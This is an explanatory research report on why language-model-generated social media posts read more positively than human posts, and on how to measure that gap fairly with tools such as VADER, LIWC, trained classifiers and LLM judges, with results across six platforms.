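# Why posts written by language models are more positive than people's posts, and how to measure and reduce the gap

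## What the gap is and what one needs to know to study it

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, tend to write social media posts that are more positive than people's posts on the same subjects. Tari, Khan and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Leveraging GPT for the Generation of Multi-Platform Social Media Datasets for Research*, using 1,000 tweets about the 2022 US midterm elections. They showed ChatGPT a few of the tweets at a time, had it write similar ones, and ran both collections through a neural network that labels a post positive, neutral or negative. The network labelled 32% of the human tweets positive and 47% negative, compared with 57% and 29.5% of the generated tweets.

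The positivity gap is the difference between the two positive shares, here about 25 percentage points. Net sentiment, the positive share minus the negative share, was −14.6 for the people and +27.5 for the model. It picks up changes that the positivity gap misses. If a model made half of the negative posts neutral and left the rest alone, the positivity gap would be zero, but the collection would be much milder. Neutralisation, in which positive and negative posts both drift towards neutral, is a different fault and needs a different remedy. It did not happen with the election tweets, whose neutral share fell from 21% to 13.5%. Both neutralisation and a shift towards positive lower fidelity, which is how closely a generated collection matches the human one it should resemble.

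### Why people generate posts

Researchers have trouble getting access to the billions of real posts that exist. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free data interface for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, 2026). According to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), Bluesky has an open interface, TikTok makes researchers apply, and X charges for data except in cases covered by the EU's Digital Services Act. That law requires very large platforms to give vetted researchers access to public data to study systemic risks (Bekavac and Mayer, *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, 2026). In July 2026, the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). In Britain, a taskforce still found significant barriers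 to access that September (Gardener, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, 2026).

Even researchers who have the posts often cannot share them. Public Twitter datasets typically contain only tweet IDs, so the next team must pay X for the text, and some of the tweets will no longer be available. Tari and colleagues would like researchers to be able to publish generated posts in place of real ones. But someone still needs the real posts to check the generated ones against, and the restrictions that make generation attractive also make that check harder.

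A second use of model-written posts is as training data for classifiers. A program that detects sarcasm or suicidal talk has to learn from many labelled examples, and such posts are rare. Hartvigsen and colleagues had GPT-3 write ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and benign statements, and found that training on it improved the detection of toxic text. Other researchers fill simulated communities with accounts run by a model to test changes, such as a new way of ranking posts, before trying them on real users. Many people also ask an AI assistant to draft or polish their posts.

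How much the gap matters depends on what the posts are for. If the members of a simulated community are too pleasant, they will quarrel less often than real people do. The extra cheer may suit someone polishing a job announcement, but probably not someone complaining about a landlord.

### How a model comes to write a post

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write, the software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The text the user supplies at the start is called the prompt.

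Tari and colleagues first simply asked the model for a Twitter post on the 2022 elections. After several rounds, it was returning the same tweet with a new emoji or a different hashtag. They then switched to a few-shot prompt, which includes example posts for the model to imitate. Their prompt contained three randomly chosen real posts and asked for three new ones true to the examples' content and style. The version that produced the 57% figure also named the platform. The gap therefore appeared even though the model was imitating human tweets, nearly half of which were negative.

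Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. If a word has probability *p* at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* its probability is proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*. For example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 changes the probabilities of three candidate words from 60%, 30% and 10% to about 69%, 26% and 5%. Raising the temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal. A related setting, top-p, excludes the least likely words. Tari and colleagues found that temperatures above 1 gave varied but very artificial posts, and that temperatures below 0.7 mostly gave copies of the examples. The 57% figure comes from a temperature of 1.

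The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. In the first, developers adjust the network until it predicts the next word well across a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common online. In the second stage, developers turn the base model into an instruction-tuned model. They usually train it on examples of requests with good answers, and then on preference data, which are sets of answers that people or other models have marked as better or worse. Training on preference data makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. It is one suspected source of the gap, since raters may prefer friendly answers to sour ones. GPT-3.5-turbo, the model that wrote the election tweets, is instruction-tuned, as are nearly all the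 assistants that the public uses.

### Sentiment, emotion, toxicity and stance

Consider an invented post: "Delighted the council has scrapped the cycle lane. Best news all year!"

The post's sentiment, the attitude or feeling it expresses on a scale from negative to positive, is positive. Its emotion is joy. Emotion is a finer category than sentiment, since anger, fear and grief are all negative but make for very different posts. The post is not toxic, because it contains nothing rude, insulting or threatening. Its stance, meaning whether the writer is for or against something, is against the cycle lane.

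If the post also said "Enjoy the bus, you Lycra clowns," it would be mildly toxic, but its joy and stance would stay the same. Its sentiment would then depend on the labeling convention, because someone who mocks an opponent may be in an excellent mood and still have a negative attitude. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) ran into this problem in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* when they paid people to label more than 4,000 tweets for both sentiment and stance. They gave sarcasm and ridicule a separate answer option and then counted those tweets as negative, though another team could reasonably have decided otherwise.

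Sentiment and stance are the two concepts that people most often confuse, but a post can support a position in negative language. In the larger part of the tweets that Mohammad and colleagues collected, 54% of those on whether climate change is a real concern agreed that it is and only 4% disagreed, yet half used negative language, since people who are worried about something tend to sound worried. *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media* (Aldayel and Magdy, 2019) found negative sentiment in 56% of the supportive tweets in Mohammad and colleagues' collection, and in 54% of the supportive posts in a second collection of 6,324 replies on antisemitism, gender, immigration and LGBTQ topics. A post can also take a side with no detectable tone. *Stance Detection* (2023) gives the example "I'm voting for Joe Biden", which might come from an enthusiast or from someone who dislikes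 every candidate.

Mohammad and colleagues also measured how well sentiment could predict stance at best. They used human sentiment labels to avoid a scoring program's errors, and for each topic they chose whichever rule did better, "positive means in favour" or "positive means against". On a scale to 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, this scored 53 on average over five topics. Always guessing the most common stance scored 40, and a simple classifier based on short runs of words and letters scored 58. Sentiment therefore gives some information about stance, but not enough to be used in its place. A generated collection could have the right balance of supporters and opponents and still be far too cheerful, and a positivity gap doesn't prove that a model has changed anybody's opinion.

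### The writing tasks

"Generating posts" covers several different jobs, and they call for different comparisons.

In the election study, language models write new posts from examples. No generated tweet corresponds to a particular human tweet, so one can only compare the two collections as wholes.

When a model writes a reply or a continuation, it is given text that a person wrote, either a post to answer or the opening words of a post to finish. Researchers can often compare the model's output with a real reply or ending. The tone of the given text may also make the output more or less positive.

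In a rewriting task, the model paraphrases, corrects or polishes a complete human post. This gives the cleanest comparison, because each output has exactly one original with the same content. If the model rewrites the cycle-lane post as "Pleased to see the council reconsidering its transport plans", a reader can tell that the post has become more positive just by comparing the two versions.

Finally, a persona prompt has the model write as a particular person, such as a retired bus driver who votes conservative and dislikes cyclists. The natural human comparison is with posts by people who fit the description. Such posts are often hard to find, and an invented person has none. The description can also complicate the comparison by suggesting a tone.

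### The human baseline is not neutral

The words people commonly use already lean positive, so a positive lean in a model's posts isn't necessarily the model's doing. In *Positivity of the English Language*, Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues (2012) merged the 5,000 most common words from each of four sources into a list of 10,222 different words. They had people rate how happy each word made them feel, from 1 to 9 with 5 as neutral, and collected 50 ratings per word. Of the common words on Twitter, 72% scored above neutral, compared with 79% for Google Books, 78% for the *New York Times* and 64% for song lyrics. In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014) studied 24 collections of text in 10 languages and found that the median word was above neutral in every collection.

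These are ratings of single words out of context, and Dodds and colleagues warn against concluding that every text is positive. In *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*, Aithal and Tan (2021) found more positive words than negative ones even in unfavourable reviews of restaurants, films, hotels, products and scientific papers. Reviewers write "not great" and "I was excited to try this place", for example. Only about 11% of the positive words came directly after "not" or a similar word, but a trained classifier run on whole sentences classified 65% of those containing positive words as negative. Counting positive words will therefore make almost any collection of texts seem more positive than it reads.

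The vocabulary's lean toward positive words cannot by itself explain the positivity gap, either. The people who tweeted about the midterms drew on the same vocabulary, and only a third of their tweets were positive.

Whole posts vary widely in how positive they are. Among the human posts that Tari and colleagues scored, the positive share ran from 10% on Reddit to 67.5% on Instagram. The Reddit posts were about the elections, while the Instagram posts were by Dutch influencers, many of whom had something to sell. Because topic and author differed too, the difference can't be attributed to the platform alone.

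In *Topics and Sentiment Surrounding Vaping on Twitter and Reddit*, Wu, Kasson and colleagues (2022) come closer to isolating the effect of the platform. They collected posts about vaping from both sites over the same three months of 2019, during an outbreak of lung injuries, and scored them with VADER, a program that rates text from −1 to +1 using a word list and simple rules. VADER labelled 74% of the Reddit posts and 30% of the tweets positive, whereas in the election data Reddit was the less positive site. Some of the 44-point difference probably comes from VADER itself. The Reddit posts averaged 211 words and the tweets 27, and the difference shrank to 13 points when human coders read a sample from each site. However, the coders judged sentiment towards vaping, which is close to stance, so they and VADER were not measuring quite the same thing.

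How positive people's posts are also depends on when they were written. *Fine-tuned Sentiment Analysis of COVID-19 Vaccine–Related Social Media Data* reports that 55% of vaccine tweets were positive in March 2021 and 36% were later. *Echoes in the Sky* (Wang, Salloum and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47% of Bluesky posts about Donald Trump were negative and 36% were positive. The lead of negative posts over positive ones grew from 2 percentage points in August 2024 to about 15 in January 2026, and it reached 45 among posts on public health.

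Even the same person writes in different tones on different platforms. Manikonda, Meduri and Kambhampati (2016), in *Tweeting the Mind and Instagramming the Heart*, compared the posts of people with accounts on both Twitter and Instagram. These people used negative-emotion words more often on Twitter and positive-emotion words equally often on both.

So the claim that models are too positive is incomplete unless it specifies which people they are compared with, where those people post, and on what topic. If 50% of a model's posts were positive, that would be 18 points too high to match the election tweets and 17.5 points too low to match the influencers' Instagram captions.

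## Setting up a fair comparison and scoring sentiment

To measure the gap, a researcher chooses human posts, has a model write comparable ones, scores both sets with the same tool, checks some of the scores by hand, and reports the difference with its uncertainty. A mistake at any step can produce a false gap or hide a real one.

### Choosing the human posts

The human posts should match the generated ones in topic, period and platform, because all three affect how positively people write. They should also match in length and language, because these affect the scoring tools. It is best to choose the human posts before generating any, because a researcher who chooses afterwards may unintentionally pick ones that make the model look good.

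It is not always obvious which human posts to use as the reference, and the choice can change the result. Tari, Šereiva and colleagues (2025), in *Towards High-Fidelity Synthetic Multi-platform Social Media Datasets via Large Language Models*, put example posts from several platforms into the same prompt, so the output did not belong to any one platform. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote election posts this way, 27.4% of them were positive, 10 percentage points more than in the pool of human posts that supplied the examples. But the same output was slightly less positive than the study's human tweets, of which 28.8% were positive.

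If the prompt includes human posts as examples, the comparison should use other posts from the same source. Otherwise, a model that copies its examples will seem to do very well. It also helps to split the human posts at random and compare the two halves, since the difference between them is the smallest gap that generated posts can be expected to reach.

Some posts collected as human may have been written by a language model or with its help. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, cite estimates that about 38% of posts on Medium and Quora show signs of help from a language model, compared with under 3% on Reddit. If models make posts more positive, including such posts in the human reference set will make the gap look smaller than it is. Posts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 largely avoid this problem, but they can't cover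 more recent topics.

### Generating the posts

The prompt, number of examples, temperature and model version have to stay the same for the whole collection. When Tari and colleagues tried six combinations of prompt and settings on the election tweets in 2024, the positivity gap ranged from 17 to 26 points. Anyone who tries several prompts should report the results for all of them.

A fair comparison also has to account for the posts that a model fails to write. Chen and Chen asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to polish online comments from a collection used in toxicity research. It declined to rewrite 7.5% of them, nearly all at the hostile end. Suppose a model rewrote the 1,000 election tweets without changing their tone, but refused 75 negative ones. The positive share of the remaining tweets would rise from 32.2% to 34.8%, a gap of 2.6 points that comes entirely from refusals.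 The solution is to report the refusal rate and calculate the gap twice, once against all the human posts and once against only those the model rewrote.

Any cleaning, such as removing links or hashtags, should be the same for both collections, because models and people use these features at different rates and some scoring tools are sensitive to them.

### VADER

VADER is popular because it is free, fast and easy to inspect. It starts from a list of about 7,500 words, slang terms, abbreviations and emoticons. To make the list, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) had ten people rate each of more than 9,000 candidates from −4 to +4. They dropped any candidate with an average of zero or widely scattered ratings. "Okay" has a value of 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

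The program looks up each word of a post and adjusts its value by a few rules. *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, by Hutto, Klein and colleagues, gives the numbers used in the Natural Language Toolkit, a widely used Python library. A "not" shortly before a word multiplies its value by −0.74. An intensifier such as "very" moves the value further from zero by up to 0.293, and capital letters move it further by 0.733 if the rest of the post isn't in capitals. If the post contains "but", the program halves the values before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5. Each exclamation mark, up to four, strengthens the total by 0.292.

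In the invented post "The service was not good, but the food was GREAT!!", "good" contributes 1.9 × −0.74 × 0.5, or about −0.70, and "GREAT" contributes (3.1 + 0.733) × 1.5, or about 5.75. The exclamation marks add 0.58, bringing the sum to about 5.63.

The final step squeezes this sum, *s*, into the range from −1 to +1:

score = *s* / √(*s*² + 15)

The post about the restaurant gets 0.82, close to the top of the scale, although half of it is a complaint.

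The formula makes VADER sensitive to length. A sum of 2 gives a score of 0.46, and a sum of 4 gives 0.72. If a model writes two sentences, each as pleasant as a person's single sentence, the model's post will score as more positive. A longer complaint also scores as more negative. But because common English words lean positive, lengthening a post on a dull subject will more often raise its score than lower it. PyPI's *VADER-Sentiment-Analysis*, the description of a downloadable version of the program, recommends scoring long texts sentence by sentence. Averaging those scores removes most of the length effect.

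Turning scores into labels requires cut-offs, and VADER's own documentation is inconsistent about them. A version on PyPI gives ±0.05 as the typical values, while vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring* gives ±0.5. By the formula, a post needs a sum *s* of only about 0.19 to pass 0.05, and almost any single positive word on the list is enough. To pass 0.5, it needs a sum of about 2.24. "The book was good" scores 0.44, so it is positive with the 0.05 cut-off and neutral with the 0.5 cut-off. Adding two exclamation marks raises its score to 0.54, which makes it positive under both. A model that often uses exclamation marks could therefore show a positivity gap from punctuation alone.

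*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) used the ±0.5 cut-offs to compare sentences by people and by three models. The average score was 0.135 for people, 0.146 for Gemma, 0.160 for Llama and 0.260 for GPT-4o. Only GPT-4o's average was much higher than people's, but the models generally had a larger share of positive sentences than people did. A study that uses VADER should therefore report the average as well as the shares, preferably at both cut-offs.

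VADER also handles emojis and hashtags in ways that matter for generated posts. The version on PyPI translates emojis into words before scoring. The version in the Natural Language Toolkit doesn't, and it discards single-character items, including most standalone emojis. In the 2025 study by Tari and colleagues, GPT-4o used 1.25 emojis per tweet and people used 0.39, so the choice of version could easily change the measured gap. VADER also skips words with a hashtag attached, so "#BAD" counts as neutral.

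Hutto and Gilbert reported that VADER achieved an F1 of 0.96 when sorting tweets from its own era into positive, neutral and negative. F1 is a score up to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Individual human raters scored lower, at 0.84, because the correct answer was the average of 20 people's ratings and any one person strays from the average. However, Hutto and Gilbert developed VADER themselves, and other researchers have had worse results. In the vaping study by Wu and colleagues, VADER found a much larger difference between Reddit and Twitter than human coders did. VADER also cannot detect sarcasm, so it rates "Great, the train is late again" as positive. If people are more sarcastic than the language model, this error makes human posts look more positive than they are and the gap look smaller.

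### LIWC and other word lists

LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) is an older program that psychologists often use. It calculates the share of a text's words that belong to each of several dozen categories. The version that Hutto and Gilbert describe had 406 positive emotion words and 499 negative ones. It treated "exceptional" food and "okay" food the same, as one positive word each, and it did not cover slang, abbreviations or emoticons. More recent versions also give an overall tone score from 0 to 100, where scores below 50 count as negative.

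LIWC measures proportions of words, so length affects its scores differently from VADER's. One word in four is positive in "The meal was wonderful", but only one in eight in "The meal we had on Tuesday was wonderful". VADER gives both sentences the same score. Ungless, Ross and Belle (2023), in *Potential Pitfalls With Automatic Sentiment Analysis*, tested six tools on 29,472 sentences built from templates and found that sentence length accounted for almost a quarter of the variation in LIWC's tone scores. If generated posts are longer because of added detail, they will look flatter in LIWC, whereas added enthusiasm will make them look more positive in VADER. Length is therefore the first thing to check when the two programs give different gaps.

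The templates of Ungless and colleagues differed mainly in how they described a person, for example as a "bisexual woman" or a "transgender man". These descriptions should not affect sentiment scores, but they did. VADER's word list rates "straight", "loving" and "spirit" as positive, which raises the scores of sentences about "same gender loving" and "two-spirit" people. Another word list, SentiStrength, rates "gay" and "queer" as negative. IBM's neural network gave lower scores to sentences about transgender men and women. A model that mentions certain groups more often than people do can therefore appear to have a different tone. This is plausible because a cluster around "diversity", "gay" and "minority" was among the top five topics in the election posts that Tari and colleagues generated with Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not in the human posts.

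Word lists have the advantage of counting positive and negative words separately. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) used a list of emotion words, the NRC Lexicon, on essays about self-driving cars that language models had edited. Positive words rose by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%, so the essays had become more emotional in both directions. A net score would have made the change look small, because the two increases would have largely cancelled out.

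### Classifiers trained on labelled posts

A classifier called twitter-roberta-base-sentiment-latest labelled the election tweets at the start of this report. Its developers first trained a network to predict missing words in 124 million tweets, so that it would learn the patterns of language on Twitter. They then trained it further on tweets that people had labelled positive, neutral or negative. For each new post, it calculates a probability for each label and assigns the most probable one. Because the network processes the whole post at once, it can use word order and context, which VADER captures only through a handful of rules.

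This type of classifier is least accurate on neutral posts. In *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025) tested a RoBERTa version on 3,000 tweets and found an F1 of 0.83 for positive tweets, 0.84 for negative ones and 0.73 for neutral ones. In a larger set of 7,323 neutral tweets, it mislabelled 27.3%, about half as positive and half as negative. These tweets came from the collection its developers had trained it on, so this is a favourable test.

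The same classifier did much worse on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments. It mislabelled 57.2% of the neutral comments, three quarters of them as negative. Some of the negativity that tweet-trained classifiers find on Reddit may therefore be classifier error. If a model writes Reddit posts in a style closer to tweets, the classifier may make this mistake less often on the generated posts than on the human ones, which would make the generated posts seem more positive by comparison than they are. RoBERTa can process at most 512 tokens at a time, so a researcher must cut or split longer posts, and must do it the same way for human and generated posts.

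Emotion classifiers work in the same way but have labels such as joy, anger, sadness and fear. They are useful when a collection has the right share of negative posts but the wrong kind, for example if people are angry about an election and the model's posts are merely sad. They are less suitable for measuring the positivity gap because someone has to decide which emotions count as positive, and surprise could count either way. They also often mislabel neutral text. Even a classifier trained on GoEmotions mislabelled 21% of that dataset's neutral comments.

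### Language models as judges

Asking a language model for the sentiment of each post requires no training and works in many languages, but it can be inaccurate on neutral posts. Chen and colleagues tested five models on the same neutral tweets, and the share mislabelled ranged from 62.5% for GPT-4-turbo to 90.2% for Gemma 2, which had only 2 billion parameters. Trying six prompt wordings and changing the temperature made little difference. The models' labels seemed to depend on single words. For example, GPT-3.5 labelled "I'm surprised that it will be Monday tomorrow" negative, with the explanation that the writer wasn't looking forward to the working week.

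Most of the five models mislabelled neutral tweets as positive more often than as negative, but all five mislabelled neutral GoEmotions comments as negative more often than as positive. GPT-3.5-turbo labelled 63.5% of the neutral tweets positive. The tweet-trained classifier rated 21% of the human election tweets and 13.5% of the generated ones as neutral. If those shares are right, a judge with GPT-3.5-turbo's error rate would add about 13 points of false positives to the human posts and 9 to the generated ones, which would shrink the measured gap by almost 5 points.

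All five of these models are now old. *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media* (2026) reports better results for GPT-5. On 2,700 tweets in English, Spanish, Japanese and Turkish, GPT-5's labels had an agreement of 0.80 with the majority vote of three people, compared with 0.67 to 0.71 among the people themselves. But every tweet had to be either positive or negative about the market, so the test left out the neutral posts that had caused the trouble. It also measured something closer to a forecast than to tone. Still, it suggests that newer models are good at telling positive from negative.

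The way a model is asked to judge sentiment strongly affects how much text it labels positive. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, had five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, judge the same 213 news headlines in different formats. The models rated 39.9% of the headlines positive on a scale from 1 to 6, but only 24.6% when they chose between two arbitrary letters that stood for positive and negative. When asked whether a headline was negative, so that "No" meant positive, they labeled 59.3% positive because they tended to answer "No". This spread is larger than the positivity gap in the election tweets. Lu and colleagues found no consistent bias relative to human ratings on the six-point scale, so a scale is the safer format.

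Judges are also inconsistent. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2025), in *An overview of model uncertainty and variability in LLM-based sentiment analysis*, asked GPT-4o 100 times to rate one restaurant review from 0 to 1. The ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, even at temperature 0, where 71% of them were 0.4. The team also asked Mixtral 8x22B for a label and a number in separate prompts, and the two often didn't match. This inconsistency is less of a problem than bias when measuring the positivity gap, because random errors mostly average out over 1,000 posts, while a tendency to answer "No" does not.

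Adding a second model as a check has limited value because two judges can easily share a mistake. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that language models agree more with one another than with human annotators. It also found that choosing the model with the highest F1 did not reliably reduce the bias in the final result, and for one of the concepts it studied, the better-scoring models were more biased. Ideally, the judge should also be a different model from the one that wrote the posts. Chen and Chen used Qwen3-14B as both a writer and a judge, but based their main results for that judge on text by a different model.

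### Do the tools work on machine-written text?

Developers have trained and tested nearly all of these tools on human posts. If a tool makes different mistakes on machine-written text, using it to score both collections does not make the comparison fair.

Chen and Chen tested this by having four models polish messages that people had already labelled, then checking how well classifiers trained on the originals could recover the labels. With Llama-3.1-8B, which changed 36% of the tokens, the sentiment classifier did as well on the polished messages as on the originals. The emotion intensity classifier kept 93% of its original performance, the politeness classifier 67% and the toxicity classifier 42%.

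Chen and Chen retrained the classifiers on polished messages to test whether the loss came from the classifiers or the text. Retraining recovered 39% of the loss for toxicity and 54% for politeness, so that part was due to the unfamiliar style. Polishing had probably removed the information needed to recover most of the rest, since it had made hostile and mild comments read alike.

This is evidence for measuring sentiment with a sentiment classifier rather than a toxicity score. But the labels described the original messages, and each polished message was based on one that a person wrote. Posts that a model writes from scratch may differ more from the classifier's training data, so its scores on them still need to be checked by hand.

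### Checking a sample by hand

For the check, researchers draw posts at random from both collections, mix them, and hide their sources. At least two people then label the posts using written rules, which should cover sarcasm and mockery. With 200 posts from each collection, researchers can estimate an accuracy of about 80% to within 5 or 6 points.

The important comparison is between the tool's errors on human posts and its errors on generated ones. Suppose the tool labels a fraction *a* of the truly positive posts positive, and also, wrongly, a fraction *b* of the others. If *a* and *b* are the same for both collections, then

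measured gap = (*a* − *b*) × true gap

With *a* = 0.85 and *b* = 0.10 for both collections, a true gap of 25 points is measured as about 19. Equal error rates shrink a gap, and only unequal rates can create one where none exists. For example, if 30% of both collections are truly positive, but *b* is 0.10 for the human posts and 0.18 for the generated ones, the tool will measure a gap of 5.6 points. When the hand check finds such a difference in error rates, one can use the two sets of rates to correct the shares, or switch to another tool.

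People will disagree about some of the posts. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that the best predictor of disagreement between language models and human annotators was how much the humans disagreed among themselves. It is worth reporting the tool's accuracy separately for posts the annotators agreed on, because if the tool fails only on posts that people also disagree about, there may be no better tool.

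### Calculating the gap

In the election tweets, the positivity gap was 24.8 points, and net sentiment was 42.1 points higher for the model than for the people.

Total variation distance covers all three labels at once. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in each label's share. For the election tweets, the differences in the positive, neutral and negative shares give (24.82 + 7.56 + 17.26) / 2, or 24.8 points. This is the smallest share of generated posts that would need a different label for the two collections to match. It equals the positivity gap here because positive was the only label with a larger share among the generated posts.

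The table shows that each of these numbers can leave something out. The second row uses Dutch influencers' captions from the same 2024 study, and the third is an invented example of neutralisation. Shares are listed as positive, neutral, negative.

| Collection | Human posts (%) | Generated posts (%) | Positivity gap | Change in net sentiment | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
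| Election tweets | 32.2 / 21.1 / 46.8 | 57.0 / 13.5 / 29.5 | +24.8 | +42.1 | 24.8 |
| TikTok captions | 53.9 / 39.0 / 7.1 | 79.5 / 14.7 / 5.8 | +25.6 | +26.9 | 25.6 |
| Invented example | 40 / 20 / 40 | 25 / 50 / 25 | −15 | 0 | 30 |

The tweets and the TikTok captions have almost the same positivity gap, but on Twitter most of the extra positive posts replaced negative ones, while on TikTok, where hardly any captions were negative to begin with, nearly all of them replaced neutral ones. Fixing the tweets would therefore require more complaints, and fixing the captions would require more plain statements such as "New video out now". In the invented example, net sentiment doesn't change, although 30% of the posts would need a different label. Total variation distance detects this difference but doesn't show its direction. It is safest to report the positive, neutral and negative shares for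 both collections, so that readers can calculate whatever measure they need.

The gap also needs a margin of error. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two positive shares and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of posts, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

With 1,000 posts in each collection, the margin of error for the election tweets is 4.2 points, so the gap lies roughly between 21 and 29 points. Halving the margin would take four times as many posts. The change in net sentiment has a larger margin, 7.7 points. Even two random samples of 1,000 human tweets with these shares would have a total variation distance of about 2.5 points on average.

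When a model rewrites existing posts, comparing each rewrite with its own original gives a more precise estimate of the gap. If 120 of 1,000 posts become positive and 40 stop being positive, the gap is 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points. Treating the originals and rewrites as unrelated samples would give a margin of around 4 points.

These margins are usually too small. They are calculated as if every post were independent, but the model wrote the election tweets in batches of three from the same examples, and posts from one batch resemble each other. A common remedy is to recalculate the gap many times on random draws of whole batches and see how much it varies. The margins also cover only chance variation in the sample of posts, not how the gap might change with another prompt, model or scoring tool.

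### When the tool or sample changes

Two studies of YouTube descriptions by Dutch influencers, both by Tari and colleagues, show how much scoring and sampling can affect measured sentiment. In the 2024 study, 58% of the descriptions were positive and 40% neutral. In the 2025 study, about 13% were positive and 84% neutral. People wrote the descriptions in both studies, so the difference didn't come from a language model.

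The samples differed, and the classifier may have too. The 2025 text names a multilingual classifier pretrained on 198 million tweets, but its footnote links to the English one from 2024. This could matter for these influencers, because Dutch words made up one of the most common topics in the 2025 posts, and an English classifier is unreliable on Dutch. The descriptions averaged about 9 links each in 2024 and 11 in 2025, so a change in how the researchers cleaned the text could also have had an effect. The positive share of the human posts was also 3 to 16 points lower in 2025 on the other five platforms, which would fit a change of classifier but doesn't prove one.

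The gap between human and generated posts changed less from study to study than the shares of positive posts did. On YouTube, the gap was 34 points in 2024 with GPT-3.5-turbo, and between 23 and 36 points in 2025 with three newer models. Each study scored its human and generated posts the same way, so whatever lowered the human share probably lowered the generated share as well. A reader who compared the human share from 2024 with the generated shares from 2025 would conclude that the models were 9 to 22 points less positive than people. Researchers should therefore score the human posts again rather than rely on published shares, and a study should give the exact name and version of its classifier so that others can repeat the scoring.

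## Posts generated from human examples on six platforms

The election tweets were one of six collections of human posts in the 2024 study by Tari, Khan and colleagues, who gathered 1,000 posts from each platform. The Facebook and Reddit posts were also about the midterms, while those from Instagram, TikTok and YouTube were captions and video descriptions by Dutch influencers. GPT-3.5-turbo imitated each platform's posts three at a time. The researchers tried two prompts, only one of which named the platform, and ran each with three sampling settings from strict to loose, which gave six generated collections per platform.

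The table lists the percentage of posts that were positive on four of the platforms. The Twitter, Reddit and TikTok figures are for the prompt that named the platform. Naming the platform made little difference for YouTube.

| Platform | Human posts (% positive) | Generated posts (% positive) | Positivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 32.2 | 57.0 | +24.8 |
| Reddit | 10 | 20.6 | +11 |
| TikTok | 53.9 | 79.5 | +25.6 |
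| YouTube | 58 | 92 | +34 |

The gap on Reddit is the smallest in percentage points, but the model still doubled the share of positive posts there. On YouTube, only about 2% of the human descriptions were negative, so nearly all of the extra positive ones must have replaced neutral ones.

### Did the prompt and the settings matter?

The researchers found no combination of prompt and settings that was best on every platform, and they drew no consistent lesson from comparing them, but their figures support naming the platform in the prompt. Doing so lowered the positive share of the Reddit posts from 29.4% to 20.6%, which cut the gap with people's posts from about 19 points to 11. It lowered the share on TikTok from 84.1% to 79.5% and changed little on the other four platforms.

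With 1,000 posts in each collection, the margin of error for these differences is 3.8 points on Reddit and 3.4 on TikTok, and both drops exceed it. These margins assume that the posts are independent, but the model wrote its posts in batches of three. In the worst case, where all three posts in a batch always have the same sentiment, 1,000 posts would give only as much information as 333 independent ones, and the margins would grow to 6.5 and 5.8 points. Only the Reddit drop would then exceed its margin.

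GPT-3.5-turbo may have learned from its training text how people on Reddit tend to write, and the name "Reddit" may convey more of this than three example posts. The study didn't test that explanation.

The evidence on sampling is weaker. The loosest of the three settings gave the highest positive share on five of the six platforms, but many of the differences between settings were within sampling error. If the settings made no difference, there would be roughly a 5% chance that one of them would come first on at least five platforms. If anything, looser sampling made posts more positive, even though it might be expected to let in more of the negative words to which a model assigns low probability.

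The gaps for the six collections of election tweets spread over about 9 points. Chance alone would typically spread them over about 4 points, or about 7 if the posts in each batch were all alike, so the choice of prompt and settings probably had some effect.

### Newer models, one platform at a time

In 2025 Tari and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on posts from the same two sources. In one part of the study, which stayed close to the older method, they gave the model three random posts from one platform and had it write two new ones. They call this prompt platform-aware, but their printed template doesn't name the platform, so it is unclear whether these models had the help that GPT-3.5-turbo got on Reddit.

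Each cell below gives the positive share and then the negative share, in per cent. The remaining posts were neutral.

| Platform | People | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 23.9 / 31.6 | 50.8 / 20.3 | 39.4 / 25.0 | 50.6 / 16.6 |
| Twitter | 26.3 / 38.3 | 44.6 / 33.4 | 35.8 / 36.0 | 49.9 / 23.3 |
| Reddit | 5.9 / 73.3 | 10.2 / 73.4 | 12.3 / 69.2 | 18.7 / 65.6 |
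| Instagram | 55.9 / 8.8 | 78.8 / 4.3 | 68.3 / 6.0 | 74.9 / 1.9 |
| TikTok | 38.7 / 13.5 | 53.4 / 13.1 | 48.8 / 14.5 | 50.0 / 5.0 |
| YouTube | 13.6 / 3.2 | 49.5 / 3.6 | 36.4 / 5.7 | 37.6 / 1.1 |

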